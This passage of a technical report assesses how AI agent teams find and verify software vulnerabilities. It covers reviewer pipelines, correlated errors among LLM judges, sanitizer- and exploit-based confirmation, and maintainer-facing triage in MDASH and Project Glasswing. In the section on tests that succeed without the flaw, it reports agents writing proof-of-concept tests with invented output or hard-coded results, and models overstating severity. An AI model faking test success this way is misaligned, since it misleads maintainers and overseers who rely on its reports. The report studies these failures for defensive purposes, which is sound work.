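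About 36 candidates survived. Agarwal also lists at least 36 outcomes, but these are a different group that includes more than 20 defects in technical specifications and three compiler bugs. The security outcomes include four CVEs and eight merged fixes without a CVE. Two of the CVEs are in libfuse, a C library for building file systems, and the other two are in lcms2 and OpenSSL, which are also written in C. If each of these 12 outcomes came from a different survivor, about a third of the survivors had led to a CVE or a merged fix by the time of publication. The remaining survivors may have been awaiting a decision or may have been false.

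If the reviewers had rejected 79% of the candidates at random, the four CVEs among the remaining candidates would suggest about 19 in the original list. Random rejection is unlikely, because reviewers had to give a reason based on the code. But the published counts don't rule out the possibility that they rejected many real flaws.

The counts also do not show how much each stage contributes. According to Agarwal, the first stage rejected about 63% of the candidates and the second about 42% of the rest. These rates account for about 134 of the 135 rejections, leaving about one for the critic from another model family, but Agarwal attributes about five to it. The figures are approximate, and Agarwal assigned rejections to stages afterwards, combining campaigns with several waves of candidates. Nobody tested the system with one stage removed.

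The design also changed during the work. Agarwal wrote 56 rules after failures in the OpenSSL campaign, and the two libfuse CVEs came before the final version. The choice of target probably mattered too, since about 15 agents produced two CVEs in libfuse while more than 80 produced none in Chrome. Agarwal, an expert in the field, chose the targets and could overrule the reviewers, and reports that the system discovered no vulnerability on its own. One expert found real flaws this way, but the results don't show how well the reviewers would perform for somebody else.

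### A flaw that did not exist

In the first OpenSSL campaign, agents reported that the library reacted differently to two kinds of corrupted encrypted message, a difference that could help an attacker decrypt other messages. More than 80 agents endorsed the report, including ten dedicated reviewers. An agent with a fresh context then compiled OpenSSL and ran a short test, which showed that the reactions were identical and the flaw did not exist.

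All the reviewers assumed that a rule for intact messages also applied to altered ones. Some had been told to refute the report, but even they did not question this assumption. Agarwal made testing mandatory after this failure, so the case does not show how the final design would have handled the report.

A reviewer with a fresh context can sometimes correct a shared mistake without running anything. In the wolfSSL campaign, three agents read the same passage of a specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong. A refuter with a fresh context noticed the error. It was also a stronger model, so it's unclear whether the fresh context or the model explains why it noticed.

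### A real flaw that the reviewers rejected

lcms2, a library for converting colours between devices, had a real flaw in the way it calculated a size. In the fourth round of review, the agents unanimously recommended against reporting it. They believed that triggering the flaw would require a file of at least 174 megabytes, which an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. After a human override, an agent with a different task looked for a smaller trigger and found one of less than 5 kilobytes. The flaw became CVE-2026-41254.

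The reviewers had treated their failure to find a practical attack as evidence that none existed. The value of such a rejection depends on how thoroughly the reviewer searched. When a reviewer instead rejects a report because of a length check, another agent can read the check and confirm that it works.

A higher rejection rate can also mean a worse result. If the recovered flaw is one of the five survivors from the two later campaigns, the reviewers alone would have rejected 26 of the 30 candidates instead of 25, and the extra rejection would have been a mistake. Agarwal suggests adding an agent that tries to revive unanimously rejected candidates, but has not tested this.

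### Why agreement is weak evidence

If ten reviewers each had an even chance of accepting a false report, and their errors were independent, all ten would accept it about one time in 1,000. But language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

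Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies. In the first set, sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, and a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 points. In the second set, sharing a company mattered more than accuracy. Choosing two accurate models from different companies therefore does not ensure that their errors are independent.

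The 60% figure does not apply directly to verifiers, because two reviewers who can only accept or reject always give the same answer when both are wrong. A more useful measure is how often both are wrong about the same candidate.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

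k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine judges are therefore worth about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, 80 judges would be worth 2.5, and adding more could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. People also disagree about some of these sentences, so disagreeing with the majority view is not always a clear error.

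Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. This estimate rests on only 17 problems, but every model also failed the same 7.9% of programming tasks graded by running the code. Voting can't help on these problems because no model has the right answer.

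### What another model family adds

A formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gives the effect of changing the second reviewer. If two reviewers wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false reports, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept a share

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The table uses the study's average correlations, 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The error rates are invented for illustration.

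| First reviewer's error rate | Second reviewer's error rate | Correlation | False reports both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 9.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% |
| 30% | 15% | 0.36 | 10.4% |

Choosing a second reviewer from another model family lowers the share of false reports that both reviewers accept by about 2 percentage points, while choosing one from the same family with half the error rate lowers it by about 6 points.

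Pairing models from different families had an even smaller measured benefit when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using linear probes instead of written answers. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, same-family pairs did slightly better, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they belonged to different families.

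These claims were not security reports, and a probe's result may differ from the model's written verdict. Chen found a similarly small difference in the written answers of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixed set of questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On a harder set, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them.

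Different errors can also be a disadvantage if a single refuter can reject a candidate. Suppose two refuters each wrongly reject 10% of real flaws. The team loses 10% of real flaws if both always reject the same ones, but 19% if their errors are independent. A refuter from another model family may therefore remove more false alarms but also discard more real flaws.

In Refute-or-Promote, the critic from another model family made only about 3% of all rejections. This understates its contribution, because it reviewed only candidates that survived the earlier stages. If 36 candidates remained after it rejected five, it rejected about one in eight. In the libfuse campaign, OpenAI's Codex also found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that Claude agents had approved, and three bugs that those agents had missed. Agarwal reports that additional Claude agents did not find these mistakes and bugs,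 but did not run a controlled comparison. The critic received a different summary of the evidence, so its success may not be due to its model family.

### Real flaws lost in review

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, checked the reports that reviewers had discarded. Their agents searched a production TypeScript program for security flaws and ordinary bugs. Each model then reviewed its own reports in a separate session. The prompt asked for an "adversarial review" and told the model to treat a report as probably false if it could not construct a concrete attack. It also warned against dismissing a real problem because the attack looked complicated.

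In 24 runs, the models rejected 1,232 reports. In a later review that included running proofs of concept, 680 of these were judged real, 541 false and 11 uncertain, so more than half of the rejections were wrong. But many of the rejected reports described a problem that the same model had accepted in another report. After the researchers removed these duplicates, the models had kept 3,979 real findings and lost 455, about 10% of the total.

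The losses varied greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98% of its real findings, while one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 77%. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected only nine reports, and six of them were real, so its 98% is not evidence that it reviewed well. Grok 4.6 also rejected nine, all of them real. However, requiring a concrete attack does not always lead reviewers to reject real flaws. In ABSENTIA, Duarte and colleagues found no loss of recall.

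In *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), agents reviewed CodeQL's alerts and could open other files in the project. The following counts are reconstructed from the published percentages:

| Agent and code | False alerts removed | Real flaws discarded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with OpenHands, Java | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands, Java | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands, Java | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
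| Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, C/C++ | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |

In Java, the agent that removed the most false alerts also discarded two thirds of the real flaws. In C and C++, Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent removed nearly all the false alerts and discarded only one real flaw. With a single prompt and no tools, it removed only 8 of the 22 false alerts and also discarded one real flaw. Without access to other files, the agent's accuracy fell from 96% to 44%, mostly because it answered "unknown".

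The C and C++ result does not show that review is safer in those languages, because the sample was small and some alerts concerned simple matters such as unused variables, which an agent can settle by searching for later uses. CodeQL alerts may also be easier to judge than a language model's reports, since the reviewer did not produce them and each comes from a known rule.

Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, ran the kind of controlled test that Refute-or-Promote lacks. In a preregistered experiment, an agent attacked deliberately vulnerable practice systems with and without a verification stage. Median precision was 47% with the stage and 35% without it. A further 40-run experiment separated the model's verdicts from the fixed rules that enforced them. The rules alone removed no false positives, so the improvement depended on the model's verdicts.

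The full system kept 93.8% of the real candidates. Moutesidis had required in advance that the lower confidence bound be at least 90%, but it was 87.5%, so the experiment could not rule out a larger loss of real flaws than the plan allowed. A model had also labeled which candidates were real, and its errors could have made the estimate too high or too low.

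## Running the code to confirm a report

A team can settle some disagreements about a report by running the program. In the OpenSSL case, one short test disproved a claim that more than 80 agents had endorsed. To test a report, a team usually needs a proof of concept (an input or small program meant to trigger the flaw) and a way to tell whether it did. This is much easier to tell for memory errors in C and C++ than for most flaws in Python.

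### How a test recognises a flaw

The C example at the start of the report, which writes to a fourth position in an array of three, may run without a visible problem. If developers compile it with AddressSanitizer, the program stops at the faulty line and prints the type of error. MemorySanitizer does the same for reads of memory that the program never filled, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer for mistakes such as integer overflows. Each tool detects only its own kinds of error, but it works without a description of the program's purpose, because errors such as writing outside an array are wrong in any C program.

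No such general rule covers the Python example, in which a user's input changes a database query, because the database runs the altered query and the program carries on. A test therefore needs a specific rule, for instance that a customer must never see another customer's orders, and has to check whether the program broke it. An agent that writes this rule can get it wrong. In Python, sanitizers help mainly with the C and C++ code that many packages contain.

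In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described using Claude Opus 4.6 to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities. They concentrated first on memory corruption because crashes and sanitizers make it relatively easy to validate, whereas a program with a logic error keeps working. Many crashes are not serious vulnerabilities, so Claude then criticised, deduplicated and ranked them, and human researchers validated the findings.

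*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) gave other reasons for the same choice: critical software is often written in C and C++, earlier audits have left mostly difficult flaws there, and the team had experience with memory errors. According to the paper, AddressSanitizer perfectly separates real bugs from hallucinations, and all 112 bugs the team had reported to Firefox proved real. Zero false alarms in 112 reports is statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 2.6%. The result also reflects any other checks the reports passed before Anthropic sent them, so it doesn't measure the sanitizer alone.

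A sanitizer report is strong evidence that a memory error occurred in that run. It does not show that an attacker could cause the error, or that the program is at fault. A test can produce a memory error by calling a function in a way its developers never allowed.

### How FuzzingBrain V2 divides the work

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, describe a team of agents for C and C++ that relies on sanitizers for confirmation. It runs on OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz uses fuzzers, programs that run software on huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. Each fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes the inputs to the code under test. The agents divide the work as follows:

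1. One agent reads the harness and divides the code it can reach into at most five features, such as the part of an image library that reads a file's data blocks.
2. A finder examines one function at a time and reports anything suspicious. It describes the location by the program's logic, because models often invent line numbers. A cheaper model merges duplicate candidates.
3. A verifier reads the surrounding code and checks whether test inputs can reach the suspicious point and whether existing safeguards work. Its instructions are to reject a candidate only when it is certain.
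4. Another agent writes tests for the remaining candidates and uses the result of each failed test to plan the next. Fuzzers run alongside it, some on a specific candidate and others on the whole program.
5. After a confirmed crash, a final agent corrects the description and writes the report.

Under the confirmation rule, a location counts as vulnerable only if some input makes a sanitizer report a crash there every time the program runs on it. An agent's opinion is not enough. The rule also excludes flaws that never cause a crash, such as the helpdesk program's cross-site scripting, and memory errors that appear only when several operations occur with particular timing.

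### What the 90% detection rate measures

Sheng and colleagues tested the system on 40 C and C++ vulnerabilities from the 2025 final of AIxCC, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It found 36 (90%). The competition's winner had found 29, and Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5, found 26 with up to two hours of human guidance per challenge.

The task was easier than auditing an unfamiliar project. Every flaw was known to cause a crash that a sanitizer can detect, and the researchers gave each run the right harness and sanitizer for its flaw, while the competing teams had to try all the combinations of harness and sanitizer. Half of the challenges also concerned a particular code change, which narrowed the search. Finally, the researchers built this version after competing in the final with an earlier one, so knowledge of the challenges may have influenced its design.

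They then removed one component at a time:

| Configuration | Flaws found, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 36 |
| Without fuzzing of the whole program | 35 |
| Without the verifier | 30 |
| Without the division into features | 29 |
| Without tools for observing the running program | 28 |
| Without fuzzing of specific candidates | 19 |

Most of the system's advantage over general fuzzing came from tests aimed at a specific candidate flaw. The tools for observing the running program mattered most for the 12 flaws the researchers considered hard. The full system found nine of these, but without the tools it found only one, because the agents could not tell whether their tests had reached the suspicious code.

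Removing the verifier lowered recall, even though a verifier only discards candidates. It had kept 96 candidates and rejected 938. Without it, the team spent its time testing false candidates and often ran out of time before reaching the real flaws. When tests are slow and the budget is limited, a quick review of the text can help a team confirm more flaws.

The verifier wrongly rejected one of the 36 flaws, but the system still found that flaw because it uses rejected candidates as starting points for further fuzzing. The verifier's published recall of 97% (35 of 36) covers only flaws that the system eventually found, so it leaves out any real flaw that the verifier rejected and the system never found later.

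The researchers also ran the system on current software and reported 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects. The paper's abstract gives an older count of 29 in 12 projects. Of the 41, 35 were in C and C++ projects, three in a Java project and three in a project that combines Java and C. Maintainers had confirmed 23 of the 35 by publication. The system does not yet support Python, so these results don't show how well the design would work there.

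### Python code that passes static analysis

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, looked for Python flaws that static analysers miss but a test can demonstrate. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 samples collected from three sources. Neither tool reported anything for 654 of them.

An agent built on GPT-5.4 nano then read each of the 654 files five times. A type of flaw became a candidate if the agent reported it in at least three of the five runs. This produced 394 candidates in 235 files. A second agent, built on the same model, wrote tests for each candidate and ran them in an isolated container without network access. Before writing the tests, it had to look up the definition of the weakness and some published examples. It made five attempts at each candidate, and a flaw counted as confirmed only if at least three succeeded. An error message alone did not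 count as success.

| Result | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 120 (30.5%) |
| Partly confirmed | 20 (5.1%) |
| Not triggered | 208 (52.8%) |
| Inconclusive | 46 (11.7%) |

The 120 confirmed candidates were in 83 files, or 12.7% of the 654 that had passed static analysis. The true share of vulnerable files could be higher, because the second agent tested only what the first had proposed and so could not find flaws in the 419 files where the first had proposed none. It could also be lower, because nobody checked the confirmed cases by hand and some of them may be false.

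The source of the code strongly affected the result:

| Source | Candidates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs | 315 | 106 (33.7%) |
| CyberNative, vulnerable code written by language models | 42 | 12 (28.6%) |
| SecurityEval, the synthetic test set described earlier | 37 | 2 (5.4%) |

RedCode supplied 88% of the confirmed flaws, so the overall rate mostly describes one collection of risky programs and is not a good estimate for ordinary Python projects.

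The tests also varied in how much they added to reading the code. The agent confirmed all 29 candidates in two categories of weak random numbers, where a program uses a predictable generator for something that should be unpredictable. According to Pourleyli and colleagues, the test here often only shows that the generator is not a cryptographic one. A reader can already see that in the source code, and it is harder to tell whether the program needs unpredictable numbers at that point. The agent confirmed only 7 of 35 path traversal candidates and no candidates for code injection, which can have far worse consequences.

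The same model proposed the flaw, wrote the test and judged the result, so a majority rule over five runs cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time. Pourleyli and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a second model family or having people check a sample.

It is unclear from the published counts how much code the agent ran. The agent made five attempts at each of 394 candidates, or 1,970 in total, but the paper reports only 1,304 container runs. If that figure covers all five rounds, the agent reached a verdict without running anything in at least a third of the attempts.

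### Tests that succeed without the flaw

An agent that has to produce a working test may produce one that only appears to work. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents are biased towards apparent success and sometimes write tests that do nothing useful or invent the output. *PoC-Gym* (2026) reports similar behaviour in tests for 20 Java vulnerabilities. The tests frequently looked valid when they ran, but some had the expected result written into them or imitated the flaw in their own code. To detect this, the researchers checked whether each test had run the code known to be vulnerable.

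Zhao and colleagues divided the job among agents. One checks the facts in the report, a second writes and runs the test, and a third runs it again independently and examines the evidence. They tried this on bugs of all kinds in 12 large systems, including Firefox, OpenSSL and SQLite. Compared with general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, these agents produced 37% more valid tests for real bugs and rejected 9.7 times as many false reports.

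The first agent is useful because some false reports describe the code correctly and are wrong only about the rules. In one case, a report claimed that a Rust program broke the language's rules by copying zero bytes from a null pointer. The program did do this, but the agent compared two versions of the Rust documentation and found that the rule had changed. A test that only showed the copy happening would have wrongly confirmed the report.

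### A positive result that barely changes the odds

*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Bo Chen, August 2026) examines the tests that researchers publish with their papers. Its detailed results all come from one paper's benchmark of 102 known vulnerabilities in several languages, 41 of them in Python. Each case includes a script that tries to trigger the flaw and a check for whether the script succeeded.

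Chen ran the scripts on repaired versions of the software. If a script reproduces the named vulnerability, the crash or other sign of a flaw that it triggered should disappear after the repair. Chen reached a verdict for 30 cases that had produced such a sign. It disappeared in 10 and persisted in 20. The table compares these verdicts with the benchmark's own checks.

| | Signal disappeared after the repair | Signal persisted |
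|---|---|---|
| Check announced success | 6 | 11 |
| Check did not announce success | 4 | 9 |

The checks' sensitivity, which is another name for recall, was 6 of 10, or 60%. Their specificity, the share of cases without the named flaw that they correctly left unconfirmed, was 9 of 20, or 45%. A positive result multiplies the odds that a script reproduces the right flaw by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate:

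0.60 / (1 − 0.45) = 0.60 / 0.55 ≈ 1.1.

The probability was 33% (odds of 10 to 20) before the check and 35% (odds of 6 to 11) after a positive result, so a positive result provided almost no evidence.

With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31% to 83% for sensitivity and 26% to 66% for specificity. Even at the top of both intervals, a positive result would multiply the odds by only about 2.4. Some of the repaired versions are also doubtful, because their outdated package sources did not contain the fix. In those cases the signal may have persisted because the flaw was still there, which would make the checks look worse than they were. The figures should not be applied to other papers' tests, or to a sanitizer used with a sound harness.

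Chen's examples show how a test can mislead:

- A script for an OpenSSL flaw passed a null pointer directly to a library function and crashed. The repaired version crashed too, because this misuse causes a crash in any version. The real flaw involves a malformed network message, and a comment in the script even said that it simulated the vulnerability.
- A script for a flaw in Rust's standard library deliberately raised an error as part of its set-up, and the check mistook that error for the flaw.
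- In a test of the Log4j flaw from 2021, the attack succeeded, but the check looked for a file that the script never created and reported failure.

In 58 of the 102 cases, the CVE named in the script also differed from the one on its folder. At least some of these scripts tested the wrong vulnerability, and checking only their output would not reveal this.

Running a test with harmless input is another useful control. In seven of the 16 cases where Chen could assess this, the test still signalled a flaw. Only two cases in the whole benchmark passed every control: the signal matched the published flaw and disappeared both with harmless input and after the repair. A team that has found a new vulnerability has no official repair to test against, but it can still try harmless input, or write a provisional repair and run the test again.

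### More than 200 reports on web applications

A test can also work as intended and still support a false report. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a field study. Agents built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications. Each report included a proof of concept that the agents had run on a local copy of the application.

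Another group of agents narrowed the list to flaws that a remote attacker could use, which removed about half of the reports. The researchers then checked the rest by hand, running the tests, reading the code and, for some reports, fixing the suspected flaw to see whether the test stopped working. Many of these reports were still false.

The local copy sometimes differed from the real system in important ways. In one case, an automated GitHub workflow would reveal the passwords for several important services when started. The agents had overlooked that only a developer who already had the organisation's GitHub credentials could start it, so an outsider would gain nothing.

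In other cases the agents misunderstood what the application was supposed to allow. One application had permission to use the accounts of two users, and an agent concluded that the first user could therefore reach the second user's data. But both users were entitled to the same data. A test could correctly show that the first user can read it, but the agent was wrong to think that this broke a rule.

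A sanitizer would not have helped with either mistake, since both concern permissions rather than memory. Better local copies could prevent the first kind, but preventing the second requires knowing the organisation's rules, which may not be in the code.

Bajaj and colleagues nevertheless found that running the code effectively filtered out false reports across their projects, which also included operating systems and device software. They do not say how many of the web reports were false, so readers cannot calculate precision from the study. They also do not name the applications or their languages, so readers cannot tell whether the result applies to Python.

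### Testing what an attacker gains

Defining in advance what an attacker would gain can make tests of web applications and other Python programs stricter. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of proof. A proof of vulnerability shows that a piece of code, usually in isolation, breaks a security rule. A proof of exploitability shows that an attacker gains a specific ability on a running copy of the whole system, such as reading a protected file or getting past a login.

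An ordinary program checks the second kind. To test for file access, for example, it places a random secret in a protected file and accepts the proof only if it returns the secret. An agent can't guess the secret or pass the check with a persuasive explanation. The same check works for many types of flaw and does not depend on the programming language. Similar checks cover running code, writing files, server-side request forgery, bypassing a login and making a service unavailable. People review these checks and the test environments once, so they don't have to write a new rule for every report.

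Antiproof searched 50 widely used projects with detectors written by language models, and agents then tried to prove that the candidate flaws were real. The table groups the results by each project's main language.

| Main language | Candidates | Proofs of vulnerability | Proofs of exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 13,747 | 766 | 198 |
| Python | 2,819 | 330 | 206 |
| Others | 1,008 | 116 | 106 |
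| Total | 17,574 | 1,212 | 510 |

Python projects had 62 proofs of exploitability for every 100 proofs of vulnerability, compared with 26 in C and C++ projects. A memory error may be harder for an attacker to use, because it may affect only a few bytes or the operating system may block its effects. Much of the gap comes from three C projects (FreeBSD, Fluent Bit and QEMU), which together had 303 proofs of vulnerability and only four of exploitability. Without them, the C and C++ figure would be 42. The projects also differ in purpose, so the table does not show that flaws in Python are generally easier to exploit.

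The researchers selected 100 of the 510 findings for manual review and do not report how many were false. A realistic attack on a running system is stronger evidence than a crash in isolation, but it depends on the assumptions behind the test environment. Language models helped infer how each system is normally deployed and who is trusted. If those inferences were wrong, the result could be as misleading as the GitHub workflow in Bajaj's study. The current checks also leave out cross-site scripting, one of the most common flaws in web applications.

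### When a test fails to trigger the flaw

One sound demonstration shows that a flaw exists, but a failed test covers only the inputs and conditions that the team tried. Shakevsky and colleagues say that when their checks reject a proof, this shows only that the particular proof failed. Pourleyli and colleagues make the same point about the 208 candidates that none of their tests triggered. Their containers had no network access, no outside services and only 256 megabytes of memory, so the tests could not trigger a flaw that needs a network, an outside service or more memory.

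The more often a team's tests trigger real flaws, the more a failed test counts against a reported flaw. Suppose a reported flaw has a 50% chance of being real and the tests never confirm a false one. If the tests trigger 60% of real flaws, a reported flaw that they fail to trigger still has a 29% chance of being real (0.2 / 0.7). If they trigger 90%, the chance falls to 9%. A team rarely knows this rate for unfamiliar software.

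The harness can make a flaw impossible to trigger. FuzzingBrain V2 found a memory error in a widely used text-conversion library that OSS-Fuzz was already testing. One version of the conversion function lets the caller supply the output space, and it writes some of the text before checking whether the text fits. The existing harness called a different version, which always reserved enough space, so testing more inputs would never have exposed the error.

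Timing can also hide a flaw. Bajaj and colleagues describe a memory error in the Linux kernel that survived more than four years of continuous fuzzing. It occurs only if two operations overlap within a very short time. Fuzzers concentrate on inputs that reach new code, but here the inputs reached no new code until the operations overlapped. Even after a crash, the agent failed many times before it could reproduce the error.

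Sheng and colleagues report that FuzzingBrain V2 can miss other flaws too. It tests one input at a time, so it misses flaws that require one request to damage the program's state and a second to cause the crash. A simpler bug on the same path can also crash the program first and end the search too early.

A failed test is more informative when the report is specific about what should happen. The OpenSSL report claimed a particular difference in behaviour, so one direct comparison could disprove it. A failed test can't disprove a report that a function might overflow under some input, so a team that fails to trigger the overflow should record the candidate as unconfirmed, along with the versions, settings and inputs it tried.

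## What verified reports have delivered to software projects

A team's final reports go to the software's maintainers, who have to take time to read even the false ones. In 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick estimates that reading and understanding one security report takes 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a repair. Without the verifier, the finder in the 1,000-function example produced 12 reports for each real flaw, so a maintainer would need 6 to 12 hours of reading per real flaw. The verifier reduces this to between one and a little over two hours.

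### Bounties that closed and projects that took a break

The project behind the download tool curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026, after receiving many worthless ones written by language models. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in widely used open-source software, paused in March 2026.

According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), by October maintainers had gone from receiving mostly "slop" to high-quality reports. Good reports also take maintainers time to handle, and their number has grown. Evans (2026) writes in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers were using GitHub's private reporting channel at record scale in November.

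Some projects have responded by pausing work. curl took a break called the "Summer of Bliss", and the OpenJS Foundation, which issues CVE numbers for JavaScript projects, followed its example from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on these projects. No emergency occurred during the foundation's break, and it will probably take another around the end of the year. Although the break began on 17 September, the foundation published 34 CVEs that month, more than in any earlier month.

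### The MDASH pilot

In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft described a pilot in which people checked reports before maintainers saw them. The pilot used MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents that find possible flaws, debate them and try to prove them, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). In Microsoft's own tests, MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a test driver, with no false alarms. It also found 96% of the flaws confirmed over five years in one Windows component and 100% in another.

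The pilot was harder, because nobody knew which flaws the projects contained. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that thousands of raw findings became 99 private reports for six projects. 商傳媒 describes the stages:

1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code.
2. GitHub Security Lab, the company's vulnerability research group, removed duplicates.
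3. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked by hand that the remaining problems were real and worked out how to fix them.
4. The maintainers received the confirmed findings privately, with the proposed fixes.

The manual checks took about two days per project. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 5% of the raw findings became reports. Some of the discarded findings were duplicates of real flaws, so this percentage is not the scanner's precision.

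By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and included 14 of the fixes in official releases. They had therefore accepted at least 56% of the reports, and the other 44 should not be counted as false alarms because they may have been waiting for attention. The ImageMagick maintainer said reports with verified advice made the work much more efficient. A maintainer of Netty, a Java networking library, said finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, and fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time.

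Two of the six projects, AutoGPT and FastMCP, are written mainly in Python, and ImageMagick is written in C. The others are Caddy (Go), Express (JavaScript) and Netty. 商傳媒 gives only combined totals, so the pilot does not show whether reports about Python code were more or less reliable than reports about C code.

### Project Glasswing's triage

Anthropic has published figures for a much larger effort. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows the progress of the open-source work. Its May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from a copy of the company's public dashboard in a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026). The later figures come from the dashboard that Anthropic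 (2026) updated on 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Six outside security firms review candidates for Anthropic. They reproduce each flaw, judge whether it is real and how severe, and write the report for the maintainers. This check is stricter than the one in Anthropic's 45-agent experiment, where another agent made the final decision. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%.

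That rate does not apply to the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes findings of high and critical severity and the reviewed candidates are therefore not a random sample. The rate also counts real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Of the reports that maintainers received, 63% had not gone through this review, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives.

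Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals, including the number of reports to maintainers, were lower in November than in October because many reported findings duplicated other findings by Anthropic's own models, and the company had withdrawn some.

Judging by the public records, most confirmed flaws so far appear to be in C and C++ code. About two thirds of the 95 CVE records on the November dashboard are for out-of-bounds reads or writes or use-after-free errors, and none is for a project written mainly in Python. This may be due more to the choice of projects than to the model's ability, and many findings were still secret.

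### How severe the flaws were

The May figures show separately how often the model was right about a flaw's existence and about its severity. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical, and people had checked 1,752 of these:

- 1,587 (90.6%) were real.
- 1,094 (62.4%) were real and of high or critical severity.

The security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic assessed a few cases itself. The model overestimated the severity of almost a third of the real flaws in this group.

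Maintainers disagreed with the model even more often. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers' ratings usually came from published advisories, and the gap may be different for findings they did not rate. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information.

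Garrity also questions the rate of true positives, partly because Anthropic's list of findings then contained 245 withdrawn entries and only 202 fixed ones. But a withdrawal does not necessarily mean a false alarm, because Anthropic says it can also mean that the finding duplicated a known issue or that the company edited the entry. It is harder to explain why the dashboard counted 421 patched findings when the list showed 202.

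By Garrity's account, curl received five findings from Mythos. Three were false, one was a bug without security consequences, and one was a vulnerability. Two of the five were therefore correct if any real bug counts, but only one was correct if the bug must be a vulnerability, as the model reported. Five findings are too few to contradict a 94% rate across hundreds of projects.

### Few patches so far

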